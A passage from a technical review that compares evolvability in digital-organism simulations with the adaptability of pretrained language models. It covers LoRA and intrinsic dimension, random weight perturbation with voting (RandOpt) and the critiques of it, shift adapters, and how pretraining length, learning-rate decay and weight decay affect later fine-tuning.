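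The apparent foresight described in the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025) depends on the same two demands recurring. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that such strict selection between lineages is probably uncommon in nature, though bacteria that repeatedly face a host's immune system may experience something similar, and many have mutable sites of this kind. The mutable site also evolved in only one of the four groups. A developer who kept only the training recipes whose models were easy to fine-tune would be selecting in a similar way.

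### Familiar and unfamiliar environments

The bacteria became more adaptable either by mutating more often throughout the genome or by making one useful mutation much more likely. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) found that a higher mutation rate and a better supply of useful mutations help in different circumstances. They used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for space and computing time. The programs evolved for about 30,000 generations. In some runs, the environment alternated between two states that rewarded different logical tasks, and programs suited to one state did badly in the other.

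The researchers first kept the mutation rate fixed. At the end of each run, they took the most common program and tested every version with one or two of its 100 instructions changed, more than three million versions in all. They then counted the versions that were perfectly suited to the other state:

| Environment | Median number of versions suited to the other state |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0 or 1 |
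| Rewarded tasks chosen at random about every 30 generations | 16 |
| Alternating about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Alternating about every 30 generations | about 45,800 |

Even in the best case, only about 1.5% of changes produced the other phenotype, but this was enough for lineages to switch within a few generations. The alternation had moved them to regions of genotype space where the two phenotypes were close together. Programs with more of these useful variants didn't have significantly more variants that failed to reproduce, so the move didn't reduce robustness.

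This advantage didn't carry over to new tasks. When Kumawat and colleagues moved the programs to an environment that rewarded 127 different tasks, those from alternating environments did no better than those from constant ones. But when the mutation rate could also evolve, it fell more than 100-fold in a constant environment and stayed close to its starting value of 0.001 in one that alternated every 30 generations. Programs from the 30-generation environment went on to perform a median of 42 new tasks, compared with 30 for their original ancestor and 18 for programs from an environment that alternated every three generations.

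To check that the mutation rate caused these differences, the researchers gave the evolved rates to programs from the fixed-rate runs, and the differences reappeared. When they gave the ancestor's rate to programs that had evolved their own, the differences disappeared. A good set of nearby variants therefore helped with environments the lineage had already encountered, while a higher mutation rate helped with new ones. These programs reproduced asexually and couldn't sense their surroundings, and the researchers had deliberately made it hard for one program to do well in both states.

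### When changing environments don't help

Most experiments of this kind use a single pair of environments, so their results may depend on which pair the researchers chose. In *The variability of evolvability*, Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) tested 105 pairs. Each simulated organism was a row of cells in which a gene network produced a pattern over successive steps of development. The target alternated between two patterns, and fitness measured how closely the organism matched the current one.

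Petak and colleagues examined 15 pairs in detail. In two, a growing share of offspring were fitter than their parent just after the target changed, as one would expect if the population were becoming more evolvable. In two others, the organisms evolved to produce either pattern from the same genes, depending on the starting state of their cells. Some could also produce the correct pattern from starting states they had never encountered. This made new mutations less necessary, so the share of fitter offspring fell even though the organisms coped better with change. In many of the other pairs, evolvability didn't rise by any of the researchers' measures.

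Changing targets also had mixed effects on the highest fitness a population reached. Adapting to one target sometimes left the population on a slope that led towards the other, and sometimes on a wide plateau where most mutations had no effect. By comparison, occasional bursts of random mutation improved fitness for 13 of the 15 pairs. So a developer can't assume that alternating between tasks, even related ones, will make a model more adaptable.

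Robustness and average fitness rose more consistently. Petak and colleagues suggest that populations in changing environments tend to leave narrow fitness peaks and remain on wide ones. Changing environments can therefore make a system more robust without making it more evolvable.

### Evolution as learning from past environments

Learning theory offers an explanation of when past adaptation should help with future adaptation. Richard Watson and colleagues showed that selection changes the interactions between genes in the same way a simple neural network learns which features occur together. If two traits have repeatedly been useful together, the genes can evolve so that a single mutation tends to change both. The genotype-phenotype map then contains a record of past environments. In an earlier computer study, *Facilitated Variation*, genomes that evolved under modularly varying goals likewise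 produced many phenotypes useful for related goals.

A system that learns from examples can also overfit, which means it fits those examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2015) looked for the same problem in evolution. The researchers defined 16 target phenotypes, each made of four parts, and each part could take either of two useful forms. Simulated gene networks evolved in environments that rewarded only three of the 16. The researchers then started development from random states and recorded which phenotypes the networks tended to produce.

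The rate of environmental change determined what the networks retained. When the target changed every two generations, they produced one compromise phenotype that matched none of the three targets. When it changed every four million generations, they produced only the first target. When it changed about every 40,000 generations, they produced all three targets and three new combinations of the same parts. No rate of change produced all 16 combinations.

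These networks were overfitting. At first they became better at producing both the three past targets and the other 13 in the class. Later they continued to improve on the past targets but became less likely to produce the others. Because selection never rewarded those 13, it did not prevent this decline.

Kouvaris and colleagues then tried standard remedies from machine learning. Adding random noise to the targets delayed overfitting, and a penalty on strong connections prevented the later decline. A penalty that favoured fewer connections worked best, and networks under it produced all 16 phenotypes after evolving with only three. When this penalty was too high, the networks retained nothing useful.

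A simplified calculation shows why removing connections works better than weakening them. Each part has two forms, labelled +1 and −1. Over three targets, even unrelated parts have a correlation of at least ⅓ in size, because it is the average of three products that are each +1 or −1, and their sum is always odd. Traits within the same part always occur together, so their correlation is 1. If the connections between genes have these strengths, a penalty that weakens every connection by 40% leaves 0.6 and 0.2, so the accidental link remains. A penalty that subtracts 0.4 from each, stopping at zero, leaves 0.6 and 0, so the unrelated parts can vary independently.

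Networks that generalised better also adapted faster to targets from the rest of the class. Kouvaris and colleagues tested this by fixing the interactions between genes and letting only the starting state of development evolve. This test resembles adapting a pretrained model by training only a small part of it.

Past adaptation might also help populations avoid the low peaks of a rugged landscape. In *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory*, Kounios, Clune and colleagues (2016) simulated organisms with 100 genes and 100 traits, where the value of each trait depended on others. When each gene controlled one trait, populations got stuck on local peaks and never found the best phenotype in 1,000 attempts. Once the genes had evolved suitable interactions, populations found it from all 1,000 random starting points.

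The peaks in this landscape resembled one another because they all resulted from the same interactions between traits. As the population adapted to ordinary peaks, its genes came to produce combinations of traits that also occurred on the best ones. A mutation could then change several traits together and cross a valley that would have stopped a population changing one trait at a time. The method wouldn't work on a completely random landscape, where good phenotypes have nothing in common. Kounios and colleagues also tested the evolved interactions on the landscape that had shaped them, which is easier than adapting to a different one.

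## Are larger pretrained models easier to adapt?

Larger pretrained models seem easier to adapt by two measures. Random changes to their weights improve them more often, and a very simple update is usually enough to fine-tune them. But larger models start with better scores, so they have less room to improve. Most of the evidence comes from tasks the models could already partly do, so it is weak evidence about whether larger models learn new things more easily.

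### Fine-tuning with few adjustable numbers

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, builds its correction to each weight matrix W from two much smaller matrices, B and A:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. In a LoRA of rank 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so training adjusts only 65,536 values, about 0.4% as many. The correction can still change every weight in W, but not independently, because A reduces the input to eight numbers and B computes the change in the output from those eight.

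A higher rank allows more complicated corrections, but it rarely helps much. Gröger and colleagues trained LoRAs of ranks 1 to 64 on 18 models and 17 tasks, and average accuracy varied by only about 0.3 percentage points.

Intrinsic dimension measures how few adjustable numbers fine-tuning needs. Researchers pick d random directions in weight space and let training move the model only along combinations of them:

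$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

Here θ₀ is the pretrained weights, the columns of P are the random directions, and z contains the d numbers that training adjusts. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that gives nearly the same performance as fine-tuning all the weights, usually 90% of it.

Searching a few random directions can only work if good solutions are plentiful. If only one setting of a billion weights were good, the search would almost certainly miss it. In the earlier example of a network whose output depends only on the sum of its weights, almost any direction changes the sum, so the intrinsic dimension is one however many weights there are.

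Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues applied this test to language models in 2020. They found that fine-tuning often succeeded with surprisingly few random directions, and that larger models tended to need fewer of them after the same number of pretraining steps. This suggested that larger models need smaller changes because they have already learned more of what the tasks require during pretraining. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), models learned mathematical reasoning tasks through updates to only 13 numbers.

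A "smaller" change here means one with fewer adjustable numbers, though the weights may still move a long way. Intrinsic dimension doesn't measure how many training examples a model needs or how much it will improve, but it does explain why the cost of complexity in Fisher's model needn't grow with the number of weights.

### How often random changes help

Gan and Isola used random noise instead of training to test how easily models adapt. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and tested the noisy copies. Solution density, the share of copies that beat the original by a chosen margin, rose steadily with model size for several margins, including five percentage points.

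Gan and Isola made 500 noisy copies of each model and counted those that did at least as well as the original (a margin of zero). Between the smallest model and the largest, the share rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Room to improve can't explain the GSM8K result, because the larger models had less of it. The 0.5-billion-parameter model started at 40% and the 3-billion one at 80%.

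Some of the increase in density at zero margin may occur because larger models tolerate the same amount of noise better. If noise barely affects a model, roughly half its noisy copies will match or beat the original by chance, but almost none will if noise damages the model. The increase at a margin of five points is better evidence that useful changes are more common in larger models.

Gan and Isola also asked whether the same copies did well at everything. They ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks in maths, programming, writing and chemistry, and calculated

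$$D = 1 - \bar{\rho}$$

where ρ̄ is the average correlation between the rankings for two tasks. D is 0 if the same copies are best at every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. It rose with model size, which Gan and Isola interpret as growing specialisation. However, chance also pushes D towards 1. If the copies hardly differ in ability, luck on each test mostly determines their rank, and luck on one test is unrelated to luck on another.

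In the toy experiment described earlier, random changes helped only the network that had learned several kinds of curve, which suggests that varied pretraining makes helpful changes common. A short stretch of curve was often not enough for that network to identify the kind, and small changes to its weights could shift its prediction towards one kind or another. The untrained network didn't improve even with much larger random changes, which altered its predictions but made none of them follow the curve. The effect of varied pretraining resembles that of the alternating environments in the simulations, which moved digital organisms close to useful variants. Gan and Isola leave open whether variety has the same effect in language models.

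### Guessing, selecting and voting

If helpful changes are common enough, a developer could find them by guessing. Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, has four steps:

1. Make 5,000 copies of a model and add different random noise to each.
2. Test every copy on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. Give each new question to all 50 and return their most common answer.

RandOpt raised the Countdown score of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 64.8% to 85.0%. PPO and GRPO, two standard methods that train a model by rewarding correct answers, reached 69.0% and 68.5% with the same amount of training computation. RandOpt didn't help a model with 0.1 billion parameters, and it gave a 0.5-billion-parameter model only small gains on Countdown. Its benefit grew rapidly from about 1.5 billion parameters, then shrank in the largest models as their original scores rose.

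The comparison favoured RandOpt because it used 50 answers per question while the trained models used one. The trained models reached about 79% on Countdown when Gan and Isola let them vote as well.

Many of the gains also came from better formatting. GSM8K's automatic checker rejects a correct number unless it comes after the required symbol. With a 3-billion-parameter model, RandOpt corrected only the format on 19.0% of the test questions and corrected the answer itself on another 12.3%. The original model had therefore already found the right number for about three fifths of the newly accepted answers.

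### Are the gains due to changes in the weights?

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then obtained similar ones without changing any weights. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and in this experiment it always chose the token with the highest score. To make each version of the model, they added a random number to each token's score and kept those numbers fixed for every step and every question. One version might slightly favour the word "so" throughout, while another might slightly avoid it. They then selected the best versions and took a vote among their answers, as in RandOpt.

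With 1,000 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, random biases raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, from 63.3% to 81.3%. Random changes to the weights raised it to 74.7%. This gap exaggerates the advantage of biases, because weight changes reached 80.7% when the number of copies rose to 5,000. Dufour and colleagues also compared the methods under Gan and Isola's original settings, with 5,000 versions of each kind:

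| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Original model | Plain voting | Weight changes and voting | Output biases and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 92.0% | 91.8% | 91.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.0% | 89.6% | 90.0% |
| MATH-500 | 51.0% | 67.3% | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| Classifying chemical reactions | 28.6% | 36.3% | 42.6% | 39.8% |

Across four models and seven tasks, biases and weight changes were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 cases. Biases did better in three of the remaining cases and worse in the other three.

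In plain voting, the original model answers each question 50 times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and the most common answer wins. It uses neither noise in the weights nor selection. Voting can greatly improve accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. In 50 attempts, the right answer gets about 20 votes and each wrong one about five, so the vote is almost always correct. But if one wrong answer is more common than the right one, voting lowers accuracy on that question.

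Gan and Isola reported that plain voting raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's Countdown score by only two points, to 66.8%, whereas Dufour and colleagues measured 92.0% with it. If the higher figure is right, voting alone accounts for the whole gain on that task.

Selection matters more for weaker models. On Countdown, plain voting raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 12.5% to 24.9%, while weight changes reached 33.2% and output biases 40.4%. Selection can help because each version of the model keeps the same change across questions, so its score on the 200 training examples helps predict its score on new ones. Ordinary random sampling makes fresh choices each time, so there is no fixed version to select.

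A good score after selection can also be misleading. In the chemistry task, a model could score 31.9% by always naming the most common class of reaction. Every Qwen2.5 model scored exactly 31.9% after selection and voting, whether the researchers had changed its weights or its outputs.

### What remains of the original claims

Gan and Isola made three separate claims, about competitiveness, specialisation and density. The new results most weaken the first, that RandOpt matches standard training while plain voting does worse. RandOpt does perform well, but this is no longer good evidence that the selected copies are experts, because a model with unchanged weights can do as well.

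The evidence against specialisation is indirect, because Dufour and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison of rankings across tasks. They averaged the weights of 50 selected copies, which raised the Countdown score by 1.8 points and lowered the MATH-500 score by 1.3. This is evidence against all the good copies lying in one region, but it doesn't rule out specialisation, because different specialists could also cancel out when averaged. The changes in the selected copies were also no more similar in direction than random changes. That test is weak, because in a space with so many dimensions, two random changes can share a useful component and still be almost at right angles.

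The claim about density still largely holds because density is defined by counting single copies, without voting. Dufour and colleagues found some support for it when they added noise to just one of several weight matrices in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's first block of layers, and 92–98% of the copies beat the original on the selection questions. But if almost any disturbance helps, the original probably has some common fault, such as a poor default format, that noise happens to reduce. This is more likely than nearly every random change containing a different expertise. Their language experiments stopped at 7 billion parameters, so they didn't test the increase in density up to 32 billion.

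Dufour and colleagues argue that small weight changes act mainly by shifting token scores. A linear approximation of those shifts correctly predicted 89.7% of the token choices that weight noise altered. This fits their explanation but doesn't rule out experts, since any change to a model's weights can affect its answers only through these scores. Weight noise can also shift the scores differently for each question, which a fixed bias can't do.

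### Single copies without voting

The density claim matters most for adaptation if a single changed copy outperforms the original model on new questions. Gan and Isola found that the best copy clearly beat the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, though by a smaller margin than 50 copies combined by voting. Dufour and colleagues found a much smaller gain on Countdown with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The best copy beat the original by 11 points on the questions used to select it, but by only 2.4 points on new ones.

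Most of that apparent gain was luck. When many copies have similar ability, the highest score on a short test is usually due partly to chance. On 200 new questions, the original scored 67.7%, copies with unselected noise averaged 69.4%, and a sample of selected copies averaged 69.7%. Selection therefore added only about 0.3 percentage points for individual copies.

Gröger and colleagues ran a larger search without voting. They made 300 noisy copies of each of 18 models at several noise levels, kept the 20 that did best on 32 questions, and tested those on 64 others. They counted a copy as an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the original by at least ten points on the new questions. They set each model's noise levels by how strongly the noise disturbed its internal activity, which makes the comparison less sensitive to differences in robustness.

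On GSM8K, an average of 20% of the selected copies were experts, but the share didn't rise steadily with size:

| Model | Selected copies that were experts |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters | at most 3% each |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 87% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 25% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 87% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 12% |

Limited room for improvement could explain part of this pattern, since a model that already scores 92% can't gain ten points, however many nearby changes would help it. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that solution density always increases with size. Experts were also much rarer outside maths. Across nine other behaviours, such as answering in French or copying the input, only 1.3% of the selected copies qualified.

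These experts suggest that random noise sometimes produces a rough version of what training produces. The overlap between the new problems they solved and those solved by an adapter trained on GSM8K was 1.36 times what chance would predict. The experts' effects on the model's internal activity had a median cosine similarity of 0.23 with the adapter's, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

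*Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) searches for such copies by choosing each new trial based on earlier ones, rather than sampling blindly. Dufour and colleagues accept that this kind of structured search may be useful even if the gains from voting don't depend on weight changes.

### One constant vector per layer

Gröger and colleagues found a simpler description of what fine-tuning does. At each weight matrix, LoRA adds ΔWz(x), where ΔW is the learned correction and z(x) is the activity that input x produces there. If μ is the average of z(x) over many inputs, then

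$$\Delta W z(x) = \Delta W \mu + \Delta W\,(z(x)-\mu)$$

The first term is constant, while the second varies with the input. Across 17 tasks, LoRAs retained 85% of their gain in accuracy when the researchers kept only the constant term, and 61% when they removed it. Either term alone can therefore produce much of the improvement.

They therefore trained the constant part directly, as the single vector per layer described earlier. They call this a shift adapter, and it adds its vector to the activity after each layer. It matched LoRA's average accuracy, and in a model with 1.5 billion parameters it did so with about 40,000 trainable values instead of 9.2 million. Training all the weights for the same number of steps gave an average accuracy nearly three points lower.

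The same shift can affect inputs differently because later layers process it together with the rest of the activity. Suppose a later unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Adding 2 to an input of 1 raises the output from 1 to 3, while adding 2 to an input of −3 leaves the output at zero. Similarly, a shift adapter for French moves the model towards French and the original weights produce the sentence, so the adapter doesn't contain a French sentence for every question.

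Shift adapters showed little pleiotropy on average, meaning that an adapter trained for one task had little effect on others, at least across these tasks. They raised accuracy by 12.4 points on the task they were trained for and lowered it by 0.4 points on the other 16. A random vector of equal length also lowered accuracy on those 16 tasks by 0.4 points.

A comparison within model families gives some support to the idea that larger models need simpler changes. Gröger and colleagues trained LoRAs on four tasks that involved classifying texts, answering science questions and completing sentences:

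| Model | Gain from LoRA | Share of the gain kept by the constant part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 24 points | 79% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 15 points | 85% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 11 points | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8 points | 95% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 19 points | 74% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 15 points | 78% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 14 points | 90% |

In both families, the constant part accounted for more of the improvement in larger models. But the larger models also improved less, so a simple correction may have been enough because there was less to correct. Size wasn't the only influence, since the constant part kept only 68% of the gain in Mistral-7B and none in an 8-billion-parameter model. Shift adapters trained directly came within 1.1 points of LoRA on every model, so even the small models could do without a more complicated update.

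### Bringing out an ability or adding a new one

Fine-tuning can elicit an ability that a model already has but doesn't use by default. For example, a model that can write French but normally answers in English needs only a little training to answer in French. Fine-tuning can also add information or a skill that the model lacks, such as the key to an arbitrary cipher, which someone has to supply.

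The results for LoRA's constant part reflect this difference, though not sharply. It kept 92% of the gain when the model had to apply a familiar rule, such as repeating the last word of the input, and 88% when it had to adopt a language, style or format. For ciphers and lookup tables it kept the 74% mentioned earlier, which is lower but still high because these tasks also use existing abilities. The model can already look something up in a table, and only the entries are new.

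A constant vector can also store some new information. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on tables of different sizes and counted how many entries the models could recall. The average rose to 216 of 300 entries, then fell to 115 of 500. A rank-1 LoRA recalled about 95% of the 500 entries.

Testing on cases absent from training helps distinguish stored information from an ability the model already had. With only eight training examples, shift adapters for styles and formats achieved 59% of the improvement they achieved with 80, even though all the test questions were new. For a table that assigned a word to each of the 26 letters, eight examples covered eight letters, and the model could not fill in the rest. The adapters answered 28% of questions about the eight letters in the training examples and 0.1% of questions about the other 18. A LoRA answered 48% of questions about the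 first group and none about the second.

Researchers can sometimes predict whether a shift adapter will learn a task. Gröger and colleagues gave four models lists of made-up words and asked for one of three answers according to a rule. Before fine-tuning, they checked whether a linear formula could recover the correct answer from the model's internal activity. It could for rules based on the first letter or the number of words, and shift adapters learned those rules with 70–100% accuracy. For rules based on the number of letters or vowels, both the formula and the shift adapters stayed near the 33% expected by chance. Across all the models and rules, the formula's accuracy and the shift adapters' accuracy had a correlation of 0.98.

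On the vowel rule, rank-64 LoRAs reached 52% and 55% in two models where shift adapters reached 36% and 37%. Those LoRAs had begun to add a computation that was not readily available in the original models, but they were far from performing it reliably.

Larger models can do more before fine-tuning, so they have more abilities that a small change could bring out. That could make them easier to adapt to many tasks without making new facts or skills easier to add, which limits what the other results imply about size. Gröger and colleagues ran the vowel rule and eight-example table tests only on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, so those tests don't show whether new facts or skills are easier to add to larger models.

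## Does longer pretraining make a model harder to fine-tune?

Longer pretraining can improve a base model yet make it perform worse after fine-tuning. The best-documented case is a model with 1 billion parameters. Later experiments suggest that the harm comes more from how pretraining ends than from how long it lasts.

The question matters in practice because developers now train small models on very large amounts of text. According to a common rule from 2022, training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. A larger model could have reached the same quality with less training, but it would have cost more to run.

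### Better before fine-tuning, worse after it

The developers of OLMo-1B published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at many points during pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned these checkpoints to follow instructions. For each checkpoint, they tried several learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and kept the rate that gave the best instruction following.

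Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining was better than the one with 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an AI assistant, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint was up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and 2% worse on the science questions in ARC. Its overall performance fell to about the level of a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues use the term "catastrophic overtraining" for cases where pretraining beyond some point lowers a model's performance after a later modification, though "catastrophic" overstates the effect, at least in this model.

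The decline also depended on the task. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, checkpoints with more pretraining kept scoring higher on those questions. But the later checkpoints also lost more of their language abilities, and they ended up worse than earlier ones on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but this is weak evidence that larger models are immune. The smaller model began to decline at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, and the larger ones had received only about 430. If the number of tokens per parameter determines when the decline begins, which nobody has established, a 7-billion-parameter model would begin to decline at about 17.5 trillion tokens.

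The comparison between checkpoints also has a flaw, which Springer and colleagues acknowledge. All the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one training run, and the learning rate fell during the run. Later checkpoints had therefore seen more text and trained at lower learning rates, and either difference could have caused the decline.

### Why the curve turns upward

To remove this flaw, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise to the finished weights and measured each model's perplexity on web text. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard as picking from 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

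Noise of the same size did more damage to models with longer pretraining, an effect Springer and colleagues call progressive sensitivity. Similarly, the same mutations became more harmful in the yeast populations as fitness rose. When models were fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate, those with longer pretraining also lost more of their ability to predict web text.

Longer pretraining therefore improves the original model but also makes it more fragile, so modifying it does more damage. The modified model gets better at first, then gets worse once the added damage is larger than the improvement. Its perplexity follows a U-shaped curve as pretraining gets longer.

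Springer and colleagues show how this happens in a network simple enough to analyse, which multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and then by another. The network learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also requires larger weights in both layers. Larger weights in one layer amplify any noise in the other, which raises the loss by cσ, where c depends on the amount of noise and the size of the network. Learning a pattern therefore helps the noisy network only if σ is greater than c.

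Suppose the data contain four patterns, with strengths of 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.3:

| Patterns learned | Loss without noise | Loss with weak noise (c = 0.2) | Loss with strong noise (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.34 | 13.34 | 13.34 |
| 1 | 4.34 | 4.94 | 7.34 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 1.34 | 5.34 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 5.59 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.16 | 5.80 |

(The last two columns leave out a constant that the noise adds to every row.) With strong noise, it is best to stop pretraining after the model has learned two patterns, while with weak noise every pattern is worth learning. In the experiments, more noise and higher fine-tuning learning rates also made the turning point come earlier.

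Unlike noise, fine-tuning moves the weights towards something useful. In the simple network, it can change only the patterns that pretraining has learned. Longer pretraining therefore gives the network more patterns to reuse for the new task, but also more that fine-tuning can disrupt. Springer and colleagues prove that, without a limit on how far the weights move, the loss on the original task must eventually rise if the two tasks differ enough. A penalty on movement delays the rise, but the network then learns the new task less well.

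A developer can compensate for fragility by choosing a lower learning rate, but the model may then learn too little. Springer and colleagues tested this with a 30-million-parameter model on six tasks, choosing the learning rate that worked best for the new task each time. Very long pretraining made the model worse at predicting web text after fine-tuning on four of the tasks, and worse at the new task itself in two. Only one task, a set of questions about social situations, showed neither problem.

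*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) provides independent evidence that longer pretraining can make language models less stable during fine-tuning. One example is OLMo when fine-tuned on the maths problems in GSM8K. In small vision models, longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable, so the effect doesn't hold for all neural networks.

### How a falling learning rate sharpens a model

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. Large steps keep the weights bouncing around in a valley of the loss landscape, and smaller steps let them settle near the bottom. This lowers the loss, but *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that it also leaves the model in a sharper part of the landscape, where fine-tuning does more damage.

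They define sharpness as the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Suppose that in this direction the loss is ½hx², where x is the distance from the bottom of the valley and h is the curvature. The slope is then hx, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the distance to

$$x' = x - \eta h x = (1 - \eta h)\,x$$

The weights get closer to the bottom only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, so h must be less than 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, this threshold is 200. If the curvature is 150, each step crosses the valley and ends half as far from the bottom as before. If the curvature is 250, each step ends one and a half times as far away, and the weights leave the valley. When the learning rate falls to 0.001, the threshold rises to 2,000, so the weights can also settle in the valley with curvature 250.

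In experiments with ordinary gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that level. The exact threshold may not apply to language models, because they learn from random samples of text with methods that adjust the step size for each weight. Rofin and colleagues note that there is no definitive proof that language models behave the same way.

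Rofin and colleagues first tested how the learning rate during fine-tuning affects forgetting. They fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models on Anthropic-HH at a range of learning rates. At the same training loss on the new data, models fine-tuned at higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability. Their internal activity had also drifted further from the original model's.

The likely reason is that larger steps cause more drift for the same improvement. Rofin and colleagues found that a step's drift grows roughly in proportion to its length, but the improvement grows more slowly. If a step twice as long causes twice the drift but only 1.5 times the improvement, reaching the same loss causes about a third more drift. Starting from a later, sharper checkpoint had the same effect as raising the learning rate.

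Rofin and colleagues then measured sharpness during pretraining. Calculating the curvature exactly would take too much computation for large models, so they added random noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. Two of the models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), had a constant learning rate for most of pretraining, which then fell at the end. Their sharpness stayed level during the constant phase and rose steeply when the learning rate fell. When they fine-tuned checkpoints of SmolLM3, forgetting jumped at the same point.

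Training length alone does not easily explain the jump, because SmolLM3 had already processed about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate before it occurred. But the evidence is still a correlation, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge, and developers sometimes also change the training data when the learning rate falls, as OLMo 2's did.

### Experiments that change the schedule

Several groups have tested the explanation by changing the learning rate. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained 60-million-parameter models on the same 192 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate over different shares of the run. Lowering it over the last 20% gave the best model before fine-tuning, but lowering it over the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the least forgetting for a given amount of learning on StarCoder,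 a collection of computer code. A higher maximum learning rate also reduced forgetting. Since every model saw the same amount of text, these differences came from the learning-rate schedule.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, went further and never lowered the learning rate at all. They compared the resulting models with others that used three common ways of lowering it, then fine-tuned each model at its own best learning rate:

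| Model with a constant learning rate | Score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens and 500 billion more of selected data | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The figures are differences in points from the best model trained with a falling learning rate. Keeping the rate constant made every model worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards. The gains are small, but they appear at both model sizes and after very long training. Lowering the rate also made the 1-billion-parameter models two to three times as sharp, and sharper models scored lower after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71, from only a handful of models).

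Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, provides a further test because the rounding slightly alters every weight. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) measured the damage from rounding in models of up to 32 billion parameters. In SmolLM3, the damage stayed nearly constant through trillions of tokens, then rose sharply as the learning rate fell. They also trained a model with 160 million parameters and lowered its learning rate after different amounts of text, from 12 to 100 billion tokens. The final damage was similar in every case.

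Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues conclude that the effect earlier studies attributed to the amount of data came mainly from the schedule. But their longest run had about 625 tokens per parameter, so it doesn't rule out an effect of training length at about 2,500, where OLMo-1B began to decline.

### Stronger weight decay

Developers can also keep a model adaptable through weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. The fraction is the learning rate times a setting that is usually 0.1, so with a learning rate of 0.0003, each step shrinks the weights by 0.003%.

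In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different weight decay values, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including medical questions, maths and safety. Values above 0.1 gave better results after fine-tuning. The best value for reasoning tasks was 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, and 0.3 for a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 140 tokens per parameter.

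In the model trained for longer, stronger weight decay raised pretraining perplexity from 13.6 at the usual setting to 13.7 at 0.3 and 15.0 at 1.0. Yet both models with higher perplexity did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, so a developer choosing by pretraining loss would have picked the one that fine-tuned worst.

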